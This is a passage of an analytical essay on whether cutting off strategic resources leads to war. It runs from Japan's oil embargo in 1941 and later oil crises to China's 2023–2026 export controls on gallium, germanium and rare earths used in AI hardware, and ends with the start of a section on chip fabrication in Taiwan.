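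Roosevelt apparently did not intend the freeze of 26 July to stop all oil. According to Record, he wanted a noose that he could "jerk now and then", with smaller shipments continuing under licence. He had said since October 1940 that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But the officials who issued the licences and released the frozen dollars, above all Dean Acheson at the State Department, favoured harsher measures and refused every Japanese application. Roosevelt found out after he returned from a meeting with Winston Churchill in August, and let the ban stand. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and resulted from an American policy dating back to the years after the First World War. Tokyo lost its oil either way, so the disagreement matters less for explaining Japan's response than for judging Roosevelt.

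### Stocks, deadlines and the decision for war

At the end of 1941 Japan had roughly 43 million barrels of oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told colleagues that autumn that the fleet was burning 400 tons an hour, or more than 20 million barrels a year. At that rate the navy would have used up the stock in about two years, even if the army, the air forces and civilians had used none.

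Three Japanese officials gave very different estimates of how long the oil would last, but none of them suggested that Japan could simply wait. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports Nagano's warning to the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, told a conference attended by the emperor on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces would run out of petroleum in two years.

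The September conference set a deadline of early October for diplomacy and ordered the armed forces to be ready for war by the end of October. Japan's prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, hoped to meet Roosevelt, but Washington wanted the main issues settled first. The most difficult was its demand that Japan withdraw from China. On 14 October Konoe urged Tojo, the war minister, to give way temporarily on withdrawal. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo replaced him.

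Tojo's government made two last offers in November. In the second, Japan would leave southern Indochina at once, while the United States would sell it oil, help it to obtain materials from the Dutch East Indies and stop interfering in its dealings with China. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought that accepting these terms would be close to surrender. On 26 November he again asked Japan to leave China and Indochina, and the fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor sailed the same day. Japan's government confirmed the decision for war on 1 December.

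Japan's leaders planned to cripple the American fleet, take the Indies and Malaya, fortify a ring of islands around them and negotiate from that position. They did not expect to conquer the United States. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that Japan would eventually run out of ships and materials, and wrote that it must not begin a war with so little chance of success. The inequality describes this kind of gamble, in which a state has a poor chance of winning now and expects to have none later.

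### Did oil cause the Pacific war?

Walker (2024), in *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance*, treats the Pacific war as a resource war for the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan's plans to expand southward were older than the embargo, which complicates that description. The army's 1936 programme included Southeast Asia. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and by January 1941 Yamamoto's staff was studying an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, the government resolved to advance into Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

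Japan had already accepted a risk of war by July, but Morton's account shows that its army and navy did not agree on a strategy for fighting several Western powers at once until the middle of August. The shortage also divided the leadership at first. Nagano initially advised abandoning the pact with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington, and Konoe kept seeking such an agreement until October.

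The embargo therefore explains well why Japan attacked in December 1941 and why so many of its leaders agreed to a war they doubted they could win, but it does not explain why they wanted an empire. Japan could probably have regained American oil by leaving China, so the dispute over China was as necessary to the war as the embargo. Meierding likewise classes the attack on the Indies as an oil campaign, not a classic oil war.

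Conquest solved the problem only briefly. Japan captured the oil fields of the Indies within months, but it then depended on sea lanes that American submarines could attack, instead of on an American supplier. A navy officer, Atsushi Oi, had pointed out before the war that getting oil and getting it home were different tasks. In 1941 planners expected to lose 800,000 to a million tons of merchant shipping a year. By the third quarter of 1943, quarterly losses of cargo ships alone exceeded 600,000 tons, and in the first quarter of 1944 Japan lost more than 200,000 tons of tankers.

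### The German drive on the Caucasus

In the summer of 1942 Germany sent an army group towards the Soviet oil fields at Maikop, Grozny and Baku. Oil had much less to do with Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union a year earlier. Hitler wanted land for German settlement and the destruction of the Soviet state, and the Soviet government was already selling Germany oil under the pact of 1939, more than 800,000 tons before June 1941.

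Fear of being cut off from oil still played some part. Germany relied on synthetic fuel made from coal and on Romania's oil fields, and in June 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Romanian territory, which brought its bombers much closer to those fields. Hitler worried about this repeatedly, and it strengthened the case for attacking the Soviet Union, which he had favoured since the 1920s.

By 1942 the need for oil determined where Germany sent its army. The quick victory planned for 1941 had failed, the United States had entered the war, and fuel shortages were limiting both the army and the navy. In June Hitler told his commanders that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny. Capturing Baku would also have deprived the Soviet Union of its main oil region, which produced more than two-thirds of the country's output.

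German troops reached Maikop on 9 August and found the wells wrecked. Engineers got little oil from them before the army retreated in January 1943. Hitler had divided his forces to take Stalingrad at the same time, and they never reached Grozny or Baku. Even if they had, Germany would have lacked the tankers and railways to carry much of the oil home. The expected shortage made Germany's strategy more reckless, but the war was already under way.

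### Copeland: expected trade matters more than present trade

Dale Copeland's general theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) fits Japan well. He thinks trade can make war either less or more likely, depending on what the more dependent state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace, but if it expects to be shut out, war looks better by comparison, even when trade is currently plentiful. Copeland is trying to settle an old argument between liberals, who say that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it, and realists, who say that dependence makes states feel exposed and so more willing to fight.

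As a made-up example, suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade but would lose 30 a year if its partner cut it off, because its industry has come to rely on the imports. If it is 95 percent sure that trade will continue, peace is worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8. If it is only 60 percent sure, peace is worth 6 − 12 = −6. If war is worth −5, the country fights in the second case but not the first, even though it trades the same amount in both. It fights when its confidence drops below 62.5 percent. A country half as dependent, which gains 5 or loses 15, fights only when its confidence drops below 50 percent.

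Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and reported that it holds in 86.7 percent of cases. That percentage matches 26 out of 30, presumably the cases in which trade mattered at all. It cannot be a share of all 40, because 86.7 percent of 40 is not a whole number.

In a discussion of Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Benjamin Fordham doubts that this result means much. Copeland studied only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, leaving out long stretches of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after their dispute of 1895–96 over Venezuela's border. This selection could hide how often trade kept the peace, or how often a state expected to lose trade and did not turn to violence. The same problem affects Rasler and Thompson's list of global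 wars. Copeland's definitions also vary, since he counts China as a great power in the Opium War but not in Korea.

Fordham also disputes Copeland's claim that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions for war. Japan's leaders may not have talked about pressure at home in 1941, but assassinations in the 1930s had helped determine who those leaders were. Different leaders might have given up China when faced with the same shrinking oil stocks.

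Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that the theory does not trace expectations back to objective features of the international system. This gap matters in the Japanese case, because Tokyo's own actions in China and Indochina were largely responsible for the worsening trade it correctly expected. Anyone who uses the theory to predict a war must first predict what a state will expect, which may be the harder task.

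### Kelanic: deficits and blockades

Kelanic (2020), in *Black Gold and Blackmail*, uses two objective conditions to explain why some great powers have conquered territory to protect their oil supply while others built up reserves or made alliances. The first is the petroleum deficit, the difference between what a country produces and what it needs for its strategic aims. The second is disruptibility, or how easily an enemy's forces could stop its imports. Kelanic expects a great power to resort to conquest only if it has a large deficit and its imports are highly exposed. A review by PRIO describes the less drastic responses as self-sufficiency, such as stockpiling, and indirect control, such as an alliance with an oil producer.

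Her cases come from Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States, and include Britain's conquest of Mesopotamia, now Iraq, in the First World War. In 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that the Royal Navy ran short of fuel and had to restrict its ships' speed. The next year Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, called control of the oil in Persia and Mesopotamia a first-class war aim, and British troops occupied Mosul just after the armistice with the Ottoman Empire. As in the Caucasus, fear of losing oil supplies extended a war already under way.

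Kelanic argues that blockade is the only real threat to a great power's oil, because buyers can usually get around sanctions through the world market. Japan's experience doesn't fit this well. Sanctions cut off its oil before December 1941 without any navy stopping its tankers, because three governments controlled almost all the oil Japan could buy, and the United States alone produced most of the world's oil. The concentration of sellers probably matters as much as an enemy's ability to patrol the sea.

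Later cases are mixed. Since 1945 Japan has imported nearly all its oil by sea and relied on an alliance with the world's strongest naval power, which fits Kelanic's indirect control. China is a harder test because it imports most of its oil, much of it along routes that the US Navy could close, and has no ally to protect them. So far it has responded with stockpiles, pipelines and electric vehicles, perhaps because it has not faced an actual cut-off. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* names China as the country most likely to attack foreign oil fields, probably in central Asia or Siberia, but only during a war with the United States that had begun over something else.

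### The embargo of 1973–74

The best evidence against a simple link between oil denial and war comes from the 1970s. In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped sales to the United States and the Netherlands because those countries supported Israel. At its largest, the cut removed about 7 percent of the world's oil supply. The price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974.

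The importers did not invade, though some people considered it. In a December 1973 assessment, British intelligence took seriously the possibility that American troops would seize oil fields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi. In early 1975, after the embargo had ended, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, said he would not rule out force if the industrial world faced actual strangulation.

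It never came close to that. The United States produced about two-thirds of its own oil, and companies spread the shortage around by sending oil from other countries to the places under embargo. Governments could also cope through modest measures such as lower speed limits and rationing. An invasion would have put the wells at risk and might have brought in the Soviet Union. The Arab governments wanted a change of policy towards Israel and good prices for their oil, and they ended the embargo against the United States in March 1974.

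Japan's experience in 1973 is the most telling comparison with 1941. It imported almost all its oil and got nearly 80 percent of it from the Middle East, about the share that the United States had once supplied. In November its government issued a statement that leaned towards the Arab position on Israel, and within weeks the producers were treating it as a friendly country. To get oil in 1941, Japan's leaders would have had to give up an empire on which they had staked their careers and many thousands of lives.

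Copeland and Kelanic can both account for this, because buyers had reason to expect trade to resume and no navy was blocking the tankers. But the embargo is a reason not to treat dependence itself as a cause of war.

### Exporters with revolutionary governments

The political scientist Jeff Colgan focuses mainly on the danger from states that sell oil. His *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010) defines a petrostate as one whose net oil exports bring in at least 10 percent of its national income. From 1945 to 2001, petrostates started militarised disputes at nearly twice the rate of other states, but were targets only 30 percent more often. If the main cause were other countries trying to seize their oil, one would expect petrostates to differ more from other states in how often they were targets than in how often they started disputes.

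He then separated out revolutionary governments, whose leaders came to power by force or mass uprising and transformed the country's institutions. The table gives his estimates of how many disputes a typical state would start per year.

| | Other governments | Revolutionary governments |
|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostate | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Revolutionary governments with oil start a dispute about every two and a half years, compared with about once a decade for non-revolutionary governments, with or without oil. Colgan argues that this is because revolutions tend to select leaders who take risks, and oil income lets those leaders buy weapons and pay off opponents at home. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power after ruinous wars with Iran and over Kuwait. Oil-state leaders without revolutionary ambitions have a reason to avoid fighting, since it would interrupt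 their exports.

The sample is small, with only 125 country-years that combine oil and revolution, and most petrostates are in the Middle East. Jang and Smith (2021) argue in *Pax Petrolica?* that the evidence points to an "oil peace" instead. Their main objection, as Colgan (2021) summarises it in *Oil and War*, is that the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 alone produces his result. When Jang and Smith account separately for that war's 18 country-years, the effect of oil and revolution together is no longer statistically significant.

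Colgan had checked in 2010 that his finding held when he left out any one country, including Iraq or Iran. That does not fully answer the objection, because leaving out either of those two still leaves the other's side of their war in the data. The argument about leaders' incentives is plausible, and Libya's repeated incursions into Chad fit it. But the worldwide statistical pattern depends heavily on one region and perhaps on one war.

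### Shipping routes and outside intervention

A state can also lose its oil supply if someone else controls the route. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company. About two-thirds of western Europe's oil came through the canal, and Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, said that Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, must not have his "thumb on our windpipe". Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn in coordination with Israel.

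Egypt kept the canal open to oil tankers until the fighting began, then blocked it. The United States refused to make up the lost oil until Britain and France agreed to withdraw, so the attack caused the shortage it was meant to prevent. Oil was only one motive. France also wanted to stop Egypt's support for the rebellion in Algeria, and Eden saw Nasser as a threat to Britain's whole position in the Middle East.

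Later clashes over tanker routes mostly grew out of existing wars. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's oil trade in the 1980s, and the United States sent warships to escort Kuwaiti tankers. In April 1988, the United States sank several Iranian vessels after a mine damaged one of its frigates. Colgan (2019), in *Oil Probably Won't Cause a War with Iran*, considers oil most dangerous when it aggravates other quarrels. He was writing about the Strait of Hormuz, which then carried a fifth of the world's daily oil supply and closed in 2026.

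Oil may also draw outsiders into civil wars. Peace Science Digest's *Fueling Conflict* summarises research by Bove, Gleditsch and Sekeris (2015) that links foreign military intervention to oil in the country at war and to the intervener's demand for it. The summary reports a hundredfold increase in the likelihood that nations "go to war", but the research is about intervention in other countries' civil wars, so the figure does not directly measure the risk of war between states.

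### Is a quarter to a half of wars the right estimate?

*Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (Colgan 2013) estimates that between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 have been linked to oil, and it identifies eight routes. Four are seizure of oil, aggression by exporters, conflict over shipping routes, and civil wars that spill over. The other four are oil money for insurgents, the prospect of one state dominating the market, resentment of foreign workers in oil countries, and rivalry for a producer's favour that prevents governments from cooperating.

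The Correlates of War Project lists 21 interstate wars that began between 1973 and 2003. Four of them have a strong connection with oil: the Iran–Iraq War, Libya's war with Chad in 1986–87, the Gulf War over Kuwait and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They make up 19 percent of the total, which is less than a quarter. Another four have a looser connection. Oil money helped Egypt and Syria to fight Israel in 1973, and outside powers fought in oil-rich Angola in 1975–76. Libya sent troops to help Uganda against Tanzania in 1979. Before the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Osama bin Laden had complained about the American forces that had come to Saudi Arabia to protect the Gulf's oil states. All eight wars together make up 38 percent, which is between a quarter and a half.

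Colgan's range is therefore defensible if "connected" is meant loosely, although reaching half would take some generous judgements. A stricter test is whether a war would probably not have happened without oil, and only two or three of the 21 clearly meet it. None of the 21 began because a state was running out of oil. On this count, fear of being cut off has caused war less often since 1973 than the money earned by selling oil.

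### When denial leads to war

The comparison below leaves out the Caucasus and Mesopotamia, because those campaigns took place inside wars that had already begun.

| | Japan, 1941 | Britain and France, 1956 | Japan, 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 90% of oil imported, three-quarters of that from the United States | Two-thirds of western Europe's oil came through the canal | Almost all oil imported, nearly 80% from the Middle East |
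| Substitutes | None large enough without conquest | A longer route around Africa; American oil | Saving fuel; reduced supplies still arriving |
| Stocks | Falling, with two years left at most | Not falling before the attack | Under pressure for a few months |
| Existing conflict | War in China, which the supplier opposed | Several disputes with Egypt | None with the suppliers |
| Result | War | War, then withdrawal | Diplomatic concession |

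Dependence was high in every case, so it cannot alone explain why only some led to war. Only Japan in 1941 met all four conditions: high dependence, no adequate substitute, falling stocks and a serious conflict that the supplier was trying to influence. Suez shows that a war can begin without falling stocks if leaders distrust the person who controls the supply. The existing conflict seems to matter most, because it determines what the buyer must give up to get its supply back. The same four conditions are worth checking whenever a supplier withholds an input, including advanced chips under export controls.

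Japan's case also suggests that the terms of the cut-off matter. In November 1941 American officials drafted a three-month agreement that would have let Japan buy a limited amount of oil for civilian use. The US army and navy wanted it because they needed time to strengthen the Philippines. Hull doubted that it would work, China protested bitterly, Churchill backed the Chinese, and Washington never made the offer. Nobody knows whether Tokyo would have accepted, but its war plan provided for calling off every operation if the talks succeeded, even after the final order to attack.

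## Minerals for AI hardware

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and kept the ban in place for eleven months. Both metals are used in the equipment that powers and connects AI chips. The ban and American controls on chip exports are the clearest recent cases of one great power cutting another off from an AI input.

### What the hardware needs

An AI chip is mainly silicon, which is plentiful, with fine copper wiring. The scarcer minerals are mostly in the equipment around the chip and the machines that make it.

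Gallium combines with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips that handle high frequencies and voltages, and lasers that send data through optical fibre. Germanium goes into the glass of the fibre itself. Indium, which goes into another type of laser, is a smaller case of the same kind: USGS's *Indium* (2026) expects AI to raise demand for it. (The US Geological Survey, or USGS, is the American government's main source of mineral statistics.)

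Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Neodymium makes very strong magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help them work when hot. The motors that position silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines use these magnets, as do the motors in fans and hard disks. Cerium compounds polish wafers, and yttrium coatings protect the chambers in which chipmakers etch them. Copper carries the current in cables and transformers.

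The table shows which countries dominate each stage. The refining figure for gallium comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), and the one for germanium comes from *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026). The rare-earth mining shares are based on tonnages in *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), and the copper shares on those in *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The rare-earth refining share is an International Energy Agency estimate for 2024, reported in *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026).

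| Input | Mining, 2025 | Refining |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Mostly a by-product of processing aluminium ore | China 99% |
| Germanium | Mostly a by-product of zinc ores and some coal | China about 60% |
| Rare earths | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7%, Myanmar 6% | China 91% |
| Copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12%, China 8% | China 48%, Congo 10%, Chile 6% |

The germanium figure is the least certain, because most producers do not publish their output. For the other minerals, China's share of refining is much larger than its share of mining. For example, it refines almost half of the world's copper but mines a twelfth.

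### Why a mine is a poor prize

A country that captures an oil field can sell the crude to refineries all over the world. Rare-earth ore, by contrast, is worth little without a plant that can separate 17 chemically similar metals, and most of those plants are in China. Plants extract gallium as a by-product of making other materials, so there are no gallium mines to capture.

Myanmar shows that controlling a mine gives limited power when the ore has only one large buyer. The country's northern hills supply Chinese refineries with ore rich in heavy rare earths, the scarcer part of the group, which includes dysprosium and terbium. In October 2024 rebels of the Kachin Independence Army took the main mining area from forces allied with Myanmar's government. They could tax the ore, but China, still the only large buyer, closed border crossings, and in 2025 Chinese officials reportedly threatened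 to stop buying unless the rebels gave up an attack on the town of Bhamo.

Refineries, unlike deposits, can be built in new places. American output of refined rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to an estimated 8,900 tonnes in 2025, according to Johnston. Most of this was light rare earths, which are easier to separate than heavy ones. Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that at least five American companies were developing commercial-scale plants for heavy rare earths, but none had sustained commercial output. Global Rift cites a forecast that production of the main magnet metals outside China will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030 but still fall 36 percent short of demand.

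Price is a bigger obstacle than skill to producing gallium outside China. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. Schnebele estimates that idle plants in such countries could still produce about 100 tonnes a year, roughly five times what American industry reports using. But China can make 1,600 tonnes a year and makes only about 900, so it could easily undercut anyone who reopened a plant. A private company has little reason to take that risk without a government guarantee.

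These minerals are used in tiny quantities compared with oil. In 2025 the United States spent an estimated $366 million on imports of gallium metal, gallium arsenide wafers, germanium, and rare-earth compounds and metals. At that year's prices, the same money would have bought about as much oil as Americans use in six hours. The figure leaves out the rare earths inside imported motors and electronics, which are significant, but it suggests how cheaply a country could hold several years' supply. Few countries did so. At the end of 2025 American users held 3.4 tonnes of gallium, about nine weeks' consumption, and the government had no stockpile of heavy rare earths.

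A copper shortage would raise the cost of data centres, but no single government could cause one. Many countries mine copper, scrap provides about 30 percent of American supply, and aluminium can replace copper in power cables.

The greatest difference between these minerals and oil may be that engines burn oil, while the minerals remain in the finished equipment. A navy cut off from oil would stop within months, but a country cut off from gallium or dysprosium would keep all the chips, aircraft and missiles it already has and have trouble making more.

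### China's controls from 2023 to 2026

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. China banned all sales of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls again.

In April 2025, when President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and in May a shortage of magnets made Ford halt a car factory in Chicago for a week.

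On 9 October 2025 China added five rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to goods made abroad. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, points out that the rules covered products with even trace Chinese content. Companies that wanted the material to make the most advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. The United States had long applied similar rules to foreign goods made with American chip technology. Trump responded to China's rules by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

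Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and they agreed on a one-year truce. China paused the October rules and, soon afterwards, its ban on gallium and germanium exports. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

The truce left several controls in place. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, notes that the ban on exports to American military users still applies. As of early December 2026 the position was as follows:

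| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (August 2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

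China also used its controls against individual companies during the truce. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes how China restricted exports to ten American firms in June 2026, two weeks after the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a rare-earth supply outside China. In July the European Union put 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies under sanctions over Russia, and the next day China barred dual-use exports to 14 European companies. The European companies included a French maker of indium phosphide wafers, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). The matching numbers suggest that China was trying to respond in kind rather than escalate.

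The truce has been renewed for a shorter period. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension from 10 November to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026), and China paused its October rules for the same two months. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, wrote in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026) that the summit ended without a further extension, and that he expected AI supply chains to become the main area of rivalry.

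Two later developments were a little more encouraging. The day after the summit, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said an extension of the pact with China depended largely on whether rare earths arrived in the volume and at the pace the United States needed. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports that he expected shipments to increase. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban by two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

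### Did the ban hurt?

Kumar and Kotasthane judge China's export controls on gallium and germanium by their effect on American consumption, substitution and prices. International retail prices of high-purity gallium rose by more than 200 percent. But American industry reported using about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, and American firms made more of their own wafers. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China did not gain lasting leverage.

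Steady reported consumption of gallium doesn't show that the whole economy was unaffected, because the figure may leave out most of the gallium in imported wafers. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 tonnes in 2025. Gallium makes up nearly half the weight of gallium arsenide, so the 2022 wafers should have contained about 200 tonnes of it, ten times what industry reported using, unless the customs weights include a lot of other material.

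The switch to other suppliers was also less complete than it appears. The United States replaced Chinese gallium metal mainly with metal from Canada, Japan and Germany. Canada and Germany make no primary gallium and Japan makes about 3 tonnes a year, so a large share of this metal was probably produced in China or recycled from scrap. China's ban nominally covered resale through third countries, but China evidently did not enforce that part strictly. Strict enforcement by a government could disrupt supply much more.

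Germanium imports were affected more. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that American imports of the metal fell by 67 percent in 2025, and the average price doubled to $4,100 a kilogram. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, mostly from Canada and Belgium, so total germanium imports fell by about a quarter. Kumar and Kotasthane suggest that companies had built up stocks in the previous two years. Manufacturers also recover germanium from lens-making waste and old military equipment. There are no reliable figures for consumption, so nobody knows how many users went short.

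Rare earths have given China much more leverage. The United States depends entirely on imports for heavy rare earths, and in 2021–24 all its terbium came from China. In October 2026 dysprosium oxide sold for about $4,100 a kilogram in North America, according to Global Rift. The average Chinese export price in 2025 was $239. Some of that gap may reflect a general rise in price, but most presumably reflects how hard licences are to get. Greer's condition for extending the truce is further evidence of China's leverage, because governments don't make a trade agreement depend on something they can easily replace.

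### Stockpiles, subsidies and substitutes

In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and several other countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, a promise to cooperate on supplies for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is a statement of intent with no military obligations, and it does not itself increase the supply of minerals such as gallium.

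The money has mattered more. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* reports that the American government announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals in February 2026. That is more than thirty times the 2025 import bill given above, though the stockpile will cover many other minerals. A stockpile is most useful if it is filled before a cut-off, but China's licences limit how fast anyone can buy.

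The US defence department guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, which protects the company if China cuts prices. It also lent the company $150 million for a heavy rare-earth plant. The guaranteed price is about 60 percent above the 2025 average market price of $69, which gives some idea of what independence from Chinese supply costs.

Other projects are on a similar scale:

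- Alcoa, an American aluminium company, plans to extract about 100 tonnes of gallium a year with backing from the United States, Australia and Japan (AL Circle's *US gallium strategy*).
- The defence department gave the firm 5N Plus $18.1 million to raise its germanium refining in Utah sevenfold, to 20 tonnes a year (Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications* (2026)).
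- An American government lender approved $465 million for a Brazilian mine whose ore is rich in dysprosium and terbium.

The American plan to increase germanium refining would supply about two-thirds of what the United States used in 2021, the latest year with an estimate. The gallium plant alone would produce several times what American industry reports using.

Companies are also trying to reduce their need for these minerals. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is looking for alternatives to the rare-earth parts in its factory equipment, according to Modern Diplomacy's *TSMC Seeks Alternatives to China-Controlled Rare Earths to Safeguard Chip Production* (2026). Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several uses, and silicon competes with gallium arsenide in some phones and solar cells. But Schnebele finds that gallium chips have no effective substitute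 in many weapons.

### Force over minerals

Neither China nor the United States seems to have threatened the other with force over mineral controls. In October 2025 the United States threatened a tariff. Greer said that China raised the issue of Taiwan in Shenzhen, as it usually does, but did not link it to rare earths.

The dispute over Greenland came closer to a military confrontation. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking the island, part of the Kingdom of Denmark, by force, and the White House repeated in January 2026 that military action was an option. Denmark and several allies sent small contingents of troops. Trump then threatened tariffs on eight European countries, but on 21 January he dropped that threat and said he would not use force.

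Minerals are a poor explanation for Trump's wish to acquire Greenland. The island has about 1.5 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves, 2 percent of the world total, but has never produced any commercially. Any ore mined there would still need refining. Denmark was not withholding the minerals either, and a company listed in New York was already developing one of the largest deposits. Mike Waltz, then about to become Trump's national security adviser, said in 2025 that the issue was minerals. Trump later said the United States needed the island for national security, not minerals. Mineral wealth probably made the idea easier to promote, as coal did for some advocates of American naval stations.

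People are still fighting over land that contains minerals in eastern Congo. In 2024 the rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, whose mines supply roughly 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Chipmakers use a thin layer of tantalum to keep copper wiring from contaminating the silicon, and electronics firms use the metal in capacitors. UN experts estimated that the rebels earned about $800,000 a month by taxing Rubaya's tantalum trade, much of which went through Rwanda. The experts also reported that several thousand Rwandan troops were fighting alongside M23, which Rwanda denies. The rebels took the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025.

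Tantalum helps pay for this war, but the conflict grew out of the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and disputes over land and citizenship, long before AI created any demand for the metal. Unlike a rare-earth deposit, Rubaya is worth seizing because miners dig the ore by hand, a lorry can carry it over the border, and refineries in several countries will buy it. Meierding's argument that plunder pays when the prize is easy to carry away, as with gold and spices, also applies here.

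Congo's government has tried to use its minerals to get protection. It offered American companies access to them, and in December 2025 the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington. M23 captured another city, Uvira, within days.

### Closer to rubber than to oil

*The Dawn of a New Cold War* (Feffer 2026) sums up the rivalry as China having the rocks and America having the chips. The phrase exaggerates the importance of rocks, since China mostly has refineries, but it identifies a difference from 1941. Japan then had little that the United States could not do without, so it could only give way or fight. China and the United States can each hurt the other by withholding something and reward it by selling again. The truce between them has been extended for short periods, which also helps with the commitment problem because neither side has to trust the other for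 more than a few months. However, companies cannot plan around such short extensions.

Like the Arab oil producers in 1973, China is restricting sales to change another government's policy. Buyers are responding by recycling and developing new sources, which is more like the American response to Britain's rubber scheme in the 1920s. It is less like the search for coal, because no place is as valuable to a chipmaker as Aden was to the Royal Navy.

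The United States faces some of the conditions that drove Japan to war. It depends heavily on China for gallium and heavy rare earths, and its stocks are short. Many weapons still need these minerals because no adequate substitutes exist, but governments can expect new refineries within several years. The most important difference is that China is not asking the United States to abandon a war or give up territory in return for its minerals.

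The inequality for a declining state leads to the same conclusion. With the same cost of war and weight on the future as before, attacking would make sense for a state with an even chance of winning only if it expected that chance to fall by about six percentage points within a year. A mineral cut-off slows the production of new weapons without disabling existing ones, so a loss that large in a single year is hard to imagine in peacetime.

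In a war that used up missiles faster than factories could replace them, a shortage of dysprosium or gallium would limit how long the United States could fight. It might also make American commanders take greater risks to finish quickly, much as Germany's need for oil did in 1942.

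## Chip fabrication and Taiwan

The materials in an advanced AI chip cost much less than its fabrication. Most of that fabrication takes place in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. The most important input to AI therefore comes from the place where China and the United States are most likely to fight, though their dispute over Taiwan long predates these chips.

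### Making an advanced chip

EconPol, a European network of economic researchers, divides chip production into design, manufacturing, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Each stage needs its own equipment, materials and services. In 2022, about 70 countries took part in chip-related trade worth about $1.2 trillion.

A design firm such as Nvidia uses specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny switches. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, wash away part of the coating, and then etch or fill the bare areas. A leading chip needs more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a fault in any step can ruin the chip.

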